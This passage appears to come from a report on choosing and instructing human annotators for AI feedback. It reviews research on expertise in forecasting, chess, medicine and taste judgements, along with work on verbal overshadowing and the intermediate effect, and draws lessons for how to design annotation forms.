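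One of Tetlock's exercises complicates this apparent support for deliberate reasoning. He asked some experts to break a question into many detailed scenarios, such as the combinations of election results and downturns that might lead to the breakup of Canada. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes. Once the foxes scaled their numbers back down, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A procedure that makes people imagine more possibilities may mislead those who can already imagine many, which is a reason for caution before requiring step-by-step analysis from every annotator.

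Pooling forecasts improved the hedgehogs' accuracy, as better habits improved the foxes'. The average of all hedgehog forecasts beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs and came close to the average of the foxes, because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes were in different directions and partly cancelled out.

### How the best forecasters explain themselves

The people in Tetlock's 2005 study counted as experts because of their standing. Starting in 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments that made it possible to pick the best people by their results instead. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, moved the top 2 percent of its forecasters each year into elite teams of "superforecasters". Tetlock and colleagues found that the superforecasters did not drift back toward the average from one year to the next, although some experts he consulted had expected them to,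 as lucky winners do.

So testing can identify top experts even in a field where professional standing is a poor guide to who judges well. The tournament questions also came closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since most closed within weeks or months and every forecast got a score.

These forecasters wrote down their reasons, so we can check whether the best judges are unable to explain their judgments. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyze 69,263 first forecasts and their rationales. One program scored "dialectical complexity", roughly how far a writer weighs competing views. Another looked for comparison classes, which are references to how often similar things have happened. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, one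 forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class by noting when the last such launch had taken place.

In the project's fourth year, the groups compared as follows. Accuracy is in standard deviations above the average forecaster.

| Group | Accuracy | Words per rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | −0.07 | 28 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.01 | 46 |
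| Trained, in teams | 0.21 | 54 |
| Trained, in teams, graded on their reasoning | 0.18 | 73 |
| Superforecasters, in teams | 0.39 | 83 |

The best forecasters wrote the most, and they scored higher on dialectical complexity and comparison classes even after the researchers controlled for length. These experts could put their reasoning into words. Trained team members, the closest group here to deliberate intermediates, were less accurate than the best forecasters and wrote less.

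The fourth row is especially relevant to developers. Karvetski and colleagues report that forecasters graded on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines wrote about a third more than other trained teams without becoming more accurate. Across all the data, grading on reasoning added about 21 words and only 0.04 standard deviations of accuracy. Paying for rationales makes them longer, but it would be a mistake to expect it to also improve the labels.

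The text also reveals little about the individual who wrote it. Use of comparison classes had the strongest link to accuracy, a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the differences between forecasters. Given one rationale from a superforecaster and one from a trained team member, a statistical model identified the superforecaster's 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Forecasters' own reports of using a comparison class, made by ticking a box, correlated more weakly with accuracy, at 0.15, and only 0.29 with whether the software found one in what they wrote.

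Karvetski and colleagues kept only people who had written at least ten words on at least ten questions, so their data leave out silent experts, even brilliant ones. Superforecasters also worked in elite teams, where they had colleagues to persuade. A separate sample of 485 crowdworkers, who worked without teams, showed the same pattern more weakly, with correlations of 0.20 for dialectical complexity and 0.18 for comparison classes. Forecasting may also rely unusually heavily on explicit reasoning about frequencies, whereas someone who reads X-rays may have far less to put into words.

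### A little learning

The case against intermediates is that people with some knowledge may not know what they are missing. In four of the six studies in Sanchez and Dunning's *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), people learned by trial and error to do tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose quickly, well ahead of their accuracy, because they had soon formed elaborate and mostly wrong theories about the task. Further cases corrected some of these theories, and confidence leveled off for a while before rising again.

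*Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (Lackner et al., 2023) reports a similar peak among the public, with overconfidence highest in the middle of the knowledge range. The study used four large surveys of general science knowledge, according to Nautilus, and counted people as overconfident if they gave wrong answers when they could have said "I don't know". The researchers' institute, LIP, cautioned in a press release (2023) that the measure may not apply to other subjects and that the study does not show cause and effect.

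Neither group much resembles the deliberate intermediates of this comparison. Someone who has seen a few zombie patients is a beginner, and someone with a middling score on a public science quiz knows far less than someone with a pharmacy degree. The mechanism should still worry a developer, because the beginners reached their theories through explicit reasoning, and a fluent rationale built on such a theory would look like what the developer was paying for. Larrick and Feiler make the same point about astrologers, who can reason consistently and even eloquently when their reasoning has no connection to what happens.

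If annotators can pass on questions they can't judge, the intermediates who most need to pass may not do so. Repeated scoring seems to reduce such overconfidence. Tetlock and colleagues cite work that found about as little overconfidence among Good Judgment forecasters, most of whom were not superforecasters, as among weather forecasters. Regularly giving intermediates test questions with known answers and showing them their scores would be a cheap way to provide similar feedback.

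### Questions without an outcome

Value questions fail the feedback condition. For example, no later event will show whether a chatbot was right to refuse to write a cruel joke. People also disagree about whether value questions have valid cues at all. If anyone counts as a top expert on these questions, it should be professional moral philosophers. One modest test of their skill is whether they can keep irrelevant details from affecting their verdicts.

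In studies published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and non-philosophers familiar puzzles, such as whether it is permissible to kill one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing five, and varied the order of the cases. The order swayed philosophers about as much as non-philosophers. In the first study, it also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In the second, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, and making participants pause to reflect did not reduce it.

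The result about principles casts more doubt on philosophers' rationales. When a philosopher cites a principle, it appears to be the reason for the verdict, but the order of the questions helped produce both. Philosophers may still notice considerations that others miss, which would make their critiques valuable even if their labels are no more stable than other people's. The comparison was with non-philosophers, so it doesn't show how philosophy students would do.

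Skill may be the wrong thing to ask for on such questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles annotators can play. In the first, they extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the second, they provide evidence about something the designers do not know. In the third, they have authority, and their verdict counts because they represent the public, much as a legislature's does.

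Each role calls for different people. An annotator whose role is to extend the designers' judgement has to predict what the designers would say, and they can overrule the annotator when they disagree. A world-class specialist with firm independent views could be a poor choice for this role, and an intermediate who works carefully through written guidelines could be a good one. OpenAI took roughly this approach in 2022, when it preferred annotators who agreed with its researchers. Annotators who speak for the population get their authority from being a fair sample of it, so choosing only skilled people would undermine that authority.

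In the remaining role, evidence, an annotator is useful to the extent that their judgement is accurate. Coyne distinguishes here between questions of fact and questions about the community. Expertise is the right qualification for judging whether a drug dose is safe, but a representative sample can better answer whether most people would find a song lyric offensive than a professor of linguistics can. Annotators who extend the designers' judgement also need to know the subject if the designers want them to get the facts right.

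Coyne's argument is philosophical and has no experimental support, but it reveals a weakness in many comparisons of annotators. If experts and laypeople disagree about which answer is "more helpful", it is hard to say who was wrong without first deciding which role the annotators were playing. Coyne proposes splitting broad qualities like helpfulness into parts and choosing annotators separately for each.

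### Sorting the feedback tasks

The entries below are first guesses at where top experts are worth their price. They are inferred from the two conditions, not measured.

| Task | Valid cues? | Practice with clear feedback? | Likely edge of top experts over intermediates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Yes for whether it runs, slow for whether it is easy to maintain | Large on hard problems |
| Medical advice | Yes for most questions | Mixed, with published studies filling many gaps | Small on textbook questions, larger on unusual cases |
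| Essay quality | Yes for errors and bad arguments, doubtful for taste | Mostly other readers' opinions | Moderate for finding faults, small for overall rankings |
| Political even-handedness | Only for the factual claims | None for the overall verdict | None for the verdict itself |
| Research judgement | Good for flaws in method, weak for which idea will pay off | Slow and incomplete | Large for flaws, uncertain for promise |

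Most of the rows include both tasks that need a top expert and tasks that do not, as Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise would suggest. A developer could have pharmacy graduates check chatbots' answers about common drug interactions against a reference work, and have a senior physician judge the cases where a patient's symptoms fit no familiar pattern. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to recognize an abnormal case a mark of real expertise, so the graduates may need help even in deciding which cases to pass on.

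Political even-handedness shows why the expert's role matters as much as the conditions. A historian can say whether an answer gets an election result right, but whether the answer is fair to both parties is a separate question. Coyne would leave politically contested choices like this to a representative group.

Research judgement is probably the hardest task to staff. Seniority is an uncertain guide to who predicts well, even in the short term. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) discusses a study in which people forecast the results of experiments, and the puzzle of why undergraduates in an economics class did better than MBA students, most of whom had taken such classes. Predicting which line of research will succeed is even harder, because the answer can take years and a reviewer who rejects a proposal seldom learns what would have come of it.

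## Laboratory experiments on quick and deliberate judgement

A track record shows how often someone is right, but not whether they would have done better with more time or worse if they had to explain every verdict. Experimenters can vary how much time people have and whether they must explain themselves. The results are relevant to two beliefs that affect how developers collect feedback: that experts do best when they do not stop to think, and that asking people for their reasons is harmless.

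### First moves and final moves in chess

Chess is good for testing the first belief because players have Elo ratings, which measure their skill, and a computer can grade any move. Researchers usually use "expert" for players rated 2000 or more, though grandmasters tend to be rated around 2500 or higher.

*Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that de Groot's think-aloud studies showed that weak and strong players alike considered only a small selection of the possible moves, and that the best players quickly turned to the good ones. The masters he studied also recognized familiar patterns of pieces after a very brief look, as Bolger (1995) describes in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this with "chunks", common groups of pieces that a master sees as one unit. When they placed the pieces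 at random, the masters lost most of their advantage in remembering positions.

A master's quick judgement draws on a large store of remembered patterns. There is little reason to trust it where those patterns don't apply, which may be the case with a chatbot's stranger mistakes.

Recognition explains why a master's first idea is usually good, but not whether more thought would improve it. In 2012 Moxley and colleagues gave chess players five minutes to think aloud about each position, then compared the first move they mentioned with their final choice. Stronger players had better first moves, but on complex positions both stronger and weaker players improved on their first moves. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) took the result to mean that you're better off thinking. Final moves also distinguished strong players from weak ones better than first moves did, accounting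 for 15.2 percent of the variance in skill compared with 7.8 percent.

Chassy and colleagues object that the first move a player mentions may not be intuitive, because players usually spend a couple of minutes studying the position before they propose one. The average in de Groot's sample was 3.1 minutes. The stronger group's average rating was also only 2194, so the study provides little evidence about the very best players.

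Medvegy and colleagues (2022) dealt with both problems in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition*. They gave 34 chess players 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and four more minutes to choose a final move. Two grandmasters scored the moves from 1 to 5 with help from a chess engine. Ten of the players were masters with an average rating of 2506. The other two groups averaged 2227 and 1659, closer to deliberate intermediates. Across all players, the extra time raised the average score from 3.05 to 3.36. Both lower groups improved, but the masters' quick moves were already as good as their slow ones.

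That is the best support here for trusting a top expert's first answer, but it is weak. The test used only four positions, and the difference in how much the groups gained from extra time was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). An older experiment by Calderwood and colleagues (1988), which Chassy and colleagues summarize, supports the same conclusion. Masters' moves were about as good at roughly five seconds a move as at roughly two minutes, while players rated 1600 to 1800 played worse at the faster pace.

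Weaker players' first ideas deserve less trust than masters' do. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, gave the same four positions to 92 players, most of them well below master level. The first move these players thought of was not reliably better than their second or third, whereas the masters' first move had been. They stuck with their first move only 37 percent of the time. With more time, their average move quality rose from 2.32 to 2.93 and their share of optimal moves rose from 7 to 13 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Raab and colleagues' conclusion that quick choices were no worse than deliberate ones.

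Annotators judge something already in front of them rather than choosing moves, and Chassy and colleagues tested a task much closer to that. They showed 63 players 56 positions for five seconds each and asked who was winning, on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. The weakest players were candidate masters, and eight were rated above 2700 at a time when only 39 people in the world were. Skill accounted for 44 percent of the variance in their errors, so even among very good players, the top ones are much better at judging at a glance who is winning. The study had no condition with more time, so we can't tell how much the others would have caught up.

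All the players judged simple positions more accurately than crowded ones. Chassy and colleagues count this against the Dreyfus theory, which they read as saying that experts take in a whole situation at once, however complex. Gobet co-wrote the paper, and defenders of the theory might not accept that reading. Either way, developers can expect a five-second judgement to be less reliable on a long, complicated answer than on a short one, even from a world-class judge.

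Response times can be a misleading guide to whether deliberation improves judgement. Silicon Canals describes a study of professional games in which players with more time overall made better moves, but the moves they spent longest on tended to be worse. Neuroscience News adds that this held even when the researchers controlled for the position's objective difficulty. Players probably stop thinking when they find a good move and continue when they don't. Russek and colleagues (2025) likewise found that players think longer in positions where more calculation helps. If annotators' slowest labels are their least accurate, developers should consider whether those items were harder before concluding that deliberation reduced accuracy.

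### Doctors who stop to think

Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues (2010) made a similar comparison between doctors and medical students in *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making*. Both groups diagnosed simple and complex cases immediately, after conscious analysis, or after a distracting task that kept them from thinking about the case. Doctors did best on complex cases after conscious analysis, but the method made no difference on simple ones. Conscious analysis did not help the students with complex cases, presumably because they lacked the necessary knowledge. Oddly, distraction improved their diagnoses of simple cases.

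The distraction condition came from a theory, popular at the time, that the unconscious mind handles complex choices better than deliberate thought. In the theory's best-known experiment, 60 percent of people chose the best of four fictional cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25 percent after careful thought. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* (Calvillo and Penaloza, 2009) is among the papers that failed to reproduce the effect. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes a later test with almost 400 participants, in which about 60 percent chose the best option whatever they did beforehand.

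Studies in medicine did not support the theory either. Bonke, Zietse and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious versus unconscious thinking in the medical domain*, asked 86 experienced physicians and 57 medical students to estimate the five-year survival chances of four fictitious patients. The physicians were more accurate, but thinking consciously rather than doing something else made no difference to either group. Woolley and colleagues (2015), in *Can medical diagnosis benefit from "unconscious thought"*, also found no difference among 116 family physicians diagnosing complex cases. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, pooled the available medical studies and found no benefit from distraction.

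So the students' gain from distraction was probably a fluke. The doctors' gain from conscious analysis is harder to judge, because Bonke and colleagues found no such gain, but their task was estimating survival rather than naming a disease. Neither experiment gives a reason to stop experienced doctors from thinking. The belief that experts do best without deliberation holds up only in the weaker form that the very best sometimes lose little by answering fast.

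Intuition may serve experts better on judgements that don't break down into steps. Dane and colleagues (2012), in *When should I trust my gut*, compared people with high and low expertise in basketball and in telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people with more expertise. A judge can check a chatbot's dosage advice piece by piece, as with a chess position, but judging whether its tone suits a frightened patient is more like spotting a fake handbag.

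### Reasons that change the verdict

Asking people to think longer is different from asking them to write down their reasons. Someone can think about a chess move for five minutes without justifying it in words, and in matters of taste it seems to be the justification that harms judgement.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their major. Then everyone rated the jams. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who had written about their major, but only 0.11 for those who had written about the jams.

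If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the first group would agree with the experts on about 69 percent of pairs of jams and the second on about 54 percent. By the earlier rule that a label is worth (2p − 1)², it would take more than 20 labels from the second group to match one from the first. A study of 49 students and five jams is too small to base a budget on, but an effect even a tenth that size would matter to a developer.

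The MIT Press Reader raises a fair objection. Most students tasted all five jams before giving reasons for their opinions of any, so they may not have remembered each one clearly. In an early version of the experiment, people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but there were only five of them, too few to settle the question.

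In a second experiment, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analyzed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. The experiment used other students' course evaluations as "expert opinion", and both groups' choices matched it less well than the control group's did. Rating every attribute also made the courses look more alike. Many annotation forms require separate scores on several qualities, and if this result carries over, an overall preference given after those scores may be weaker than one given before them.

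Wilson recognized that disagreeing with experts about jam is not obviously a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore used people's own later opinions as the standard. They let 43 female students each choose a poster to take home from two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, mostly of cats. In the control group, 95 percent chose an art poster, compared with 64 percent of those who had first written down their reasons. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their posters than the control group was.

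Judging by their written reasons, students probably found it easy to say nice things about a funny cat and hard to say what was good about a Monet, so they wrote down what came easily and then adopted the opinion it implied. The opinions in students' written reasons had a correlation of 0.93 with their later ratings. A developer might take such a close match between reasons and labels as a sign of honest reporting, when the reasons had produced the labels.

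The effect depended on how much the students knew about art, which the researchers measured by the number of art courses they had taken. The table gives average liking on a nine-point scale.

| | No reasons | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer art courses: art posters | 7.39 | 5.56 |
| Fewer art courses: humorous posters | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| More art courses: art posters | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| More art courses: humorous posters | 4.17 | 4.97 |

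Students with fewer art courses reversed their preference after writing, while the others barely changed theirs. Only 35 students answered the question about courses, and the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant. But Wilson and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of political attitudes, where giving reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics but not the views of those who knew a lot. They suggest that knowledgeable people's beliefs mostly support the same verdict, so their verdict stays the same whichever beliefs come to mind.

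### Experience without vocabulary

*The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996) gives the most direct comparison of three levels of skill. Non-drinkers, untrained wine drinkers and trained wine experts tasted a red wine, then either described it in words or did an unrelated verbal task, and afterwards tried to pick the same wine out of a set. Describing the wine made only the untrained drinkers worse at recognising it. Melcher and Schooler argue that these drinkers could taste much more than they could put into words, so a poor description replaced a good memory. By their account, the non-drinkers had little perceptual skill to begin with, and the experts had the vocabulary to describe what they tasted.

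A deliberate intermediate has training, which the untrained drinkers lacked, so their results don't show that people in the middle should never explain themselves. The annotator most like these drinkers is someone who has used chatbots every day for years and has a good feel for which answers are better, but has never studied the subject or learned to edit. A pharmacy graduate judging the answer about ibuprofen has the vocabulary and should be at much less risk.

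The wine study was also small, and it measured memory rather than the quality of a judgement. Psychologists call the wider phenomenon verbal overshadowing, and it has been tested on a much larger scale. In *Registered replication report* by Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), dozens of laboratories repeated a 1990 experiment in which people watched a video of a robbery and later tried to identify the robber. People who described his face shortly before the line-up identified him about 16 percentage points less often than people who had not. When they gave the description right after the video and then waited 20 minutes, the drop was about 4 points. So the effect is real, at least for faces, and it is larger when the description comes just before the decision, as it does on an annotation form with the reasons box above the label.

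### What skilled people remember of their own judgements

Asking for the label before the reasons keeps the act of giving reasons from changing the label, but it may make the reasons worse, because people then have to reconstruct a decision they have already made. When the decision draws on a practiced skill, they may remember little of how they made it. In 2001 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked experienced golfers and novices how to putt in general and what they remembered of a putt they had just made. The experienced golfers gave fuller general accounts than the novices but remembered less about the particular putt. When Beilock and Carr gave them an oddly shaped putter, which forced them to pay attention, their memories became more detailed.

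The first part of that result goes against the idea that experts cannot state general rules, although Dreyfus and Dreyfus would probably reply that the golfers were reciting what their coaches had taught them. The second part is more worrying for rationales, because a rationale is supposed to explain one particular verdict. But putting is a physical skill and the stroke is over in a second, whereas an annotator can reread the answer and find the sentence that was wrong. Separate experiments have tested experts' memory for written medical cases.

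People can also explain a choice they never made. Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one, then sample their choice again and say why they preferred it. The researchers had secretly swapped the two. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. These were ordinary shoppers with nothing at stake, and a specialist would presumably notice more. But a fluent explanation after the fact is weak evidence that it describes what led to the choice.

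### Arranging the annotation form

The experiments on chess and doctors support giving people time, while those on jam and posters support asking for a verdict before the reasons. A form can do both if the annotator reads the answers for as long as necessary, gives a label, writes the reasons and can then change the label. The developer keeps both labels, as Medvegy and colleagues kept both the quick move and the slow one.

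Which label to train on should depend on the question. For questions about a drug interaction or a bug in code, the second label is probably better, because writing out the reasons may expose a mistake. For tone, humor or general appeal, the first label is safer, especially if the annotator has no training in the subject. Forecasting appears to be more like the drug and code questions, since grading forecasters on their reasoning did not visibly harm their accuracy.

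The order should matter least for top experts in a subject with an established vocabulary. They may also need less time on familiar items, which would lower costs, but the evidence for this comes from only ten chess masters. Deliberate intermediates need the time more, because their first idea is less likely to be their best. Protecting the first label matters most for experienced people without training, and a developer might do well not to ask them for reasons at all on questions of taste.

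Asking annotators to mark the passage that bothers them as they read is a better way to collect their reasons than asking "why did you choose B?" afterwards, because it relies less on memory.

None of these experiments had people rate AI answers, but a developer could cheaply run one that does. In each skill group, half the annotators would choose a label before giving their reasons, and the other half would give their reasons first. The developer would then compare their accuracy on items with known correct labels.

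## Laboratory experiments on explanation

After deciding when to ask for reasons, a developer has to decide whom to ask. Some of the best-known evidence for choosing intermediates is the intermediate effect, which psychologists have repeatedly found in medicine since the early 1980s. Medical students well into their training remember more of a patient's case than experienced doctors do, even though the doctors diagnose it more accurately.

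This was surprising because memory improves with skill in chess and other fields. For instance, people who know a lot about baseball remember more of a report of a game than people who know little about it.

### One patient, five levels of training

Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) tried to explain the effect in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*. They tested 120 people at the University of Limburg in the Netherlands, 24 in each of five groups: first-year health sciences students, who stood in for laypeople; medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years; and internists with at least two years of experience. The sixth-year students, who were in the last year of their program, come closest to deliberate intermediates. The internists were experienced professionals but not necessarily top experts.

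Everyone read the same 270-word description of a 27-year-old unemployed man who had come to an emergency room after four days of chills and fever. He mentioned that a cat had bitten him a week earlier and that he had briefly lost sight in one eye. He also had puncture wounds in the crook of his left arm and a heart murmur. The right diagnosis was acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of a heart valve, which he had probably caught from a contaminated needle.

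A third of each group had three and a half minutes to read the case, a third had 75 seconds and a third had 30 seconds. The researchers then asked them, without warning, to write down everything they could remember. After that, participants had unlimited time to give a diagnosis and explain the disease process behind the symptoms. The researchers scored each diagnosis from 0 to 6 and split the written answers into propositions, small statements that link two concepts, such as "The murmur was diastolic". The case contained 71 propositions.

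Diagnoses improved steadily with training, but recall did not. After three and a half minutes of reading, all three groups of medical students recalled more than the laypeople, who recalled more than the internists. After 30 seconds, recall no longer peaked at intermediate levels of training, and the sixth-year students and the internists both recalled more than everyone else. Less reading time sharply reduced recall in every group except the internists. Each combination of group and reading time had only eight people, so the exact averages are uncertain.

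The written explanations followed the same pattern. Students in the middle of the range wrote the most, and they generally wrote less after spending less time with the case. The internists wrote little regardless of how long they had read.

But a count of propositions understates what the internists conveyed. When recalling the case, they produced about five times as many summaries (inferences that condensed two or more facts into one) as the sixth-year students. The phrase "septic condition" covers 26 of the case's 71 propositions, but a doctor who writes it gets little credit in the count.

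Schmidt and Boshuizen print two of the explanations as diagrams. In one, a fourth-year student used 42 propositions and tried to account for almost every symptom. In the other, which the researchers picked at random, an internist with 11 years of experience used 10. The internist named the infected aortic valve but left out the bacteria and the blood infection that had led to it.

The student's explanation looks much more helpful, but its opening conflicts with the reference explanation, which two internists helped to write. The student says the man is probably an intravenous drug user, but then explains that the cat's bite brought in bacteria that his weakened immune system failed to clear. According to the reference explanation, the man probably made up the cat story to hide needle marks. A developer who bought the student's explanation for its detail would also be training a model on the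 claim about the cat bite.

### Why experienced doctors write less

Schmidt and Boshuizen's answer is knowledge encapsulation. A student works through a case in small steps, from bacteria in the blood to a damaged valve to a murmur. After seeing many similar patients, a doctor packs these steps into one broader concept that explains just as much, and then thinks and remembers with it. *Expertise in clinical pathology* describes a further stage in the theory, in which knowledge of a whole disease becomes an "illness script" that covers who tends to get the disease, what goes wrong in the body and what the doctor will see.

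In the ibuprofen example, a pharmacologist might reject draft A with the words "risk of hemodynamic kidney injury". A pharmacy graduate might write that ibuprofen narrows the vessels that bring blood into the kidney's filters and lisinopril relaxes the vessels that carry it out, so pressure in the filters drops and they clean less blood. On this theory, the pharmacologist knows all of that but no longer needs it to judge the draft.

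Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, tested whether experienced doctors have forgotten their basic science by having people think aloud about a case and then explain it afterwards. Experts used less biomedical knowledge than students while they worked on the case, but they had more of it. Unlike in the Dreyfus brothers' account, the expert still knows the missing steps and can supply them.

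The second experiment in the 1993 paper tested whether detailed knowledge causes the students' fuller recall. One hundred people, 20 from each level, first said aloud everything they knew about endocarditis, for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes. Then they all read the case for 30 seconds, which had been too short for the intermediate effect to appear in the first experiment, but this time it appeared. Medical students who had spoken for longer remembered more of the case, while the extra time made no difference to the internists. So detailed knowledge helped the students take in the case, but the internists seem to have understood it without going through the details.

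This experiment also produced the most useful result for a developer. When asked to say everything they knew about the disease, the internists said more than any group of students, although internists had written the shortest explanations when asked to explain a particular patient.

Schmidt and Boshuizen use this to answer the objection that busy doctors couldn't be bothered to write much. They take more seriously the objection that doctors have learned to use shorthand because they report on patients all the time. They reply that the doctors' accounts also differ in content, and that other researchers have found the effect in tasks without written recall. A developer might hope the shorthand objection is right, since a writing habit is easier to change than a way of thinking.

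### Later attempts to reproduce the effect

Five years later, van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998), in *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, repeated most of the first experiment with four cases instead of one, and the effect did not reappear. Diagnoses again improved with training, but this time recall did too, because the internists wrote far more than those in the first experiment. Shorter reading time also reduced the internists' recall as much as everyone else's.

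They could not explain why these internists had gone into more detail. They concluded that experts can represent a case either in summary or in full. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both short and long recall now fit it.

The extra cases count in the later study's favor. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, point out that how well someone diagnoses one case does not predict how well they will diagnose another, even within a specialty. A result from a single patient may therefore depend heavily on that patient.

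Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005), in *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case Recall through the Manipulation of Processing*, found that experts recalled more when told to elaborate. They gave six cases to kidney specialists, students and novices. When laboratory results came with a patient's history and examination, as they would in a clinic, the students recalled the most. When people saw only the laboratory results and had to elaborate on each one, recall rose with expertise. The instruction had no effect on the students or the novices, perhaps because they had already written down what they remembered, while the specialists had left out a good deal.

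De Bruin, van de Wiel and colleagues also varied their instructions, but the intermediate effect appeared in all three conditions. Their doctors kept thinking in summaries even under considerable pressure. The instruction that did work made people deal with each item separately, and a developer could copy it by asking annotators to comment on an answer claim by claim. Interview methods for drawing out what skilled people know use similar prompts.

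Other results fit the theory less well. In *Case representation by medical experts, intermediates and novices for laboratory data*, Verkoeijen, Rikers and colleagues (2004) found that experts recalled laboratory results more fully when they were given no patient history, but so did the students. They considered the theory only partly supported and wanted researchers to test it with something other than free recall.

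The effect also appeared when doctors worked outside their specialty. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, gave heart and lung cases to neurologists and to second- and sixth-year students. The neurologists were faster and more accurate than either group of students, but the sixth-year students remembered and explained more. Giving experts unfamiliar problems may therefore not make them explain their reasoning more fully. The evidence conflicts, however, as Schmidt and Boshuizen cite an earlier study in which medical experts gave longer and more detailed explanations of cases outside their own field.

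In dentistry, *The intermediate effect and the diagnostic accuracy in clinical case recall* (Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues, 2009) tested 61 students and 20 specialized dentists on three cases. Diagnostic accuracy rose with experience, but fifth-year students recalled more than either the dentists or the third- and fourth-year students.

Schmidt was an author of all these later studies, including the failed replication. Researchers elsewhere had reported the effect before 1993, but more confirmation from other groups would help. The finding that experienced people diagnose better looks solid. The peak in recall is common but depends on the cases and the instructions.

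Recall is also less relevant here than the written explanations, because an annotator doesn't need to recite a draft that the developer already has. The explanations are closer to a rationale or a critique. The first experiment from 1993 and the one with neurologists give the clearest comparisons of explanations, and students wrote more than doctors in both.

### When more detail means more knowledge

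The intermediate effect is about the length of explanations, meaning how much they cover, so it doesn't show whether the students' explanations were better. A rationale can also be correct, if what it states is true; faithful, if it gives the considerations that really led to the verdict; and usable, if it helps readers do something better.

Among students, length and correctness do rise together. In *‘Tell me what you know’* (Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), students at seven Brazilian medical schools had five minutes per topic to type everything they knew about heart attacks and about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The median number of correct ideas rose from 8 in the first year to 18 in the fifth for heart attacks, and from 3 to 14 for the lung disease, with most of the gain coming by the third year. Wrong ideas were rare throughout, and students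 who wrote more correct ideas tended to do better in a 120-question exam, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.56.

So a developer choosing among trainees can reasonably take a full and accurate answer as a sign of knowledge. But the study tested no practicing doctors, and only about one in eight of the invited students took part. Summarizing terms were rare in all six years, and the two scorers hardly agreed on which terms those were in the texts about heart attacks. The study doesn't show when, or whether, people start to write less.

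Schmidt and Boshuizen's data suggest that the length of an explanation becomes a misleading sign of its quality after graduation. They compared each explanation with a list of 11 key propositions that together account for all the patient's symptoms. People with more expertise, such as the internists, mentioned more of these key propositions, even though they wrote fewer propositions in total. The students wrote the longest explanations but had low scores for their diagnoses at every reading time.

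If annotators wrote about drafts in the same way, a developer who rewarded detail would favor the less accurate group. Grading rationales against a rubric would avoid this, but someone has to write the rubric, and in this experiment compiling the list of key propositions required help from two internists who knew the disease.

### Teaching someone who knows less

*Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) is the best-known experiment on how expertise affects explanation. It used the task of wiring an electronic circuit. In the first study, experts' instructions contained more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones than beginners' instructions. In the second, novices taught by beginners did better at the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions than novices taught by experts.

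The result reversed when the novices then tried a different task of the same general kind: those who had learned from experts did better. Hinds and colleagues think the experts' abstract concepts, which had made the first task harder, helped the novices apply what they had learned to the second.

Both results have a counterpart in AI feedback. An editor fixing one paragraph of draft A is like the novice with the first circuit, and "delete the sentence that says the drugs do not affect each other" helps more than a remark about kidney physiology. A reward model has to score drafts that no annotator has seen, which is more like the second circuit. The analogy is loose because a language model, unlike the novice, may know the technical vocabulary better than the annotator does, in which case abstract wording would do little harm.

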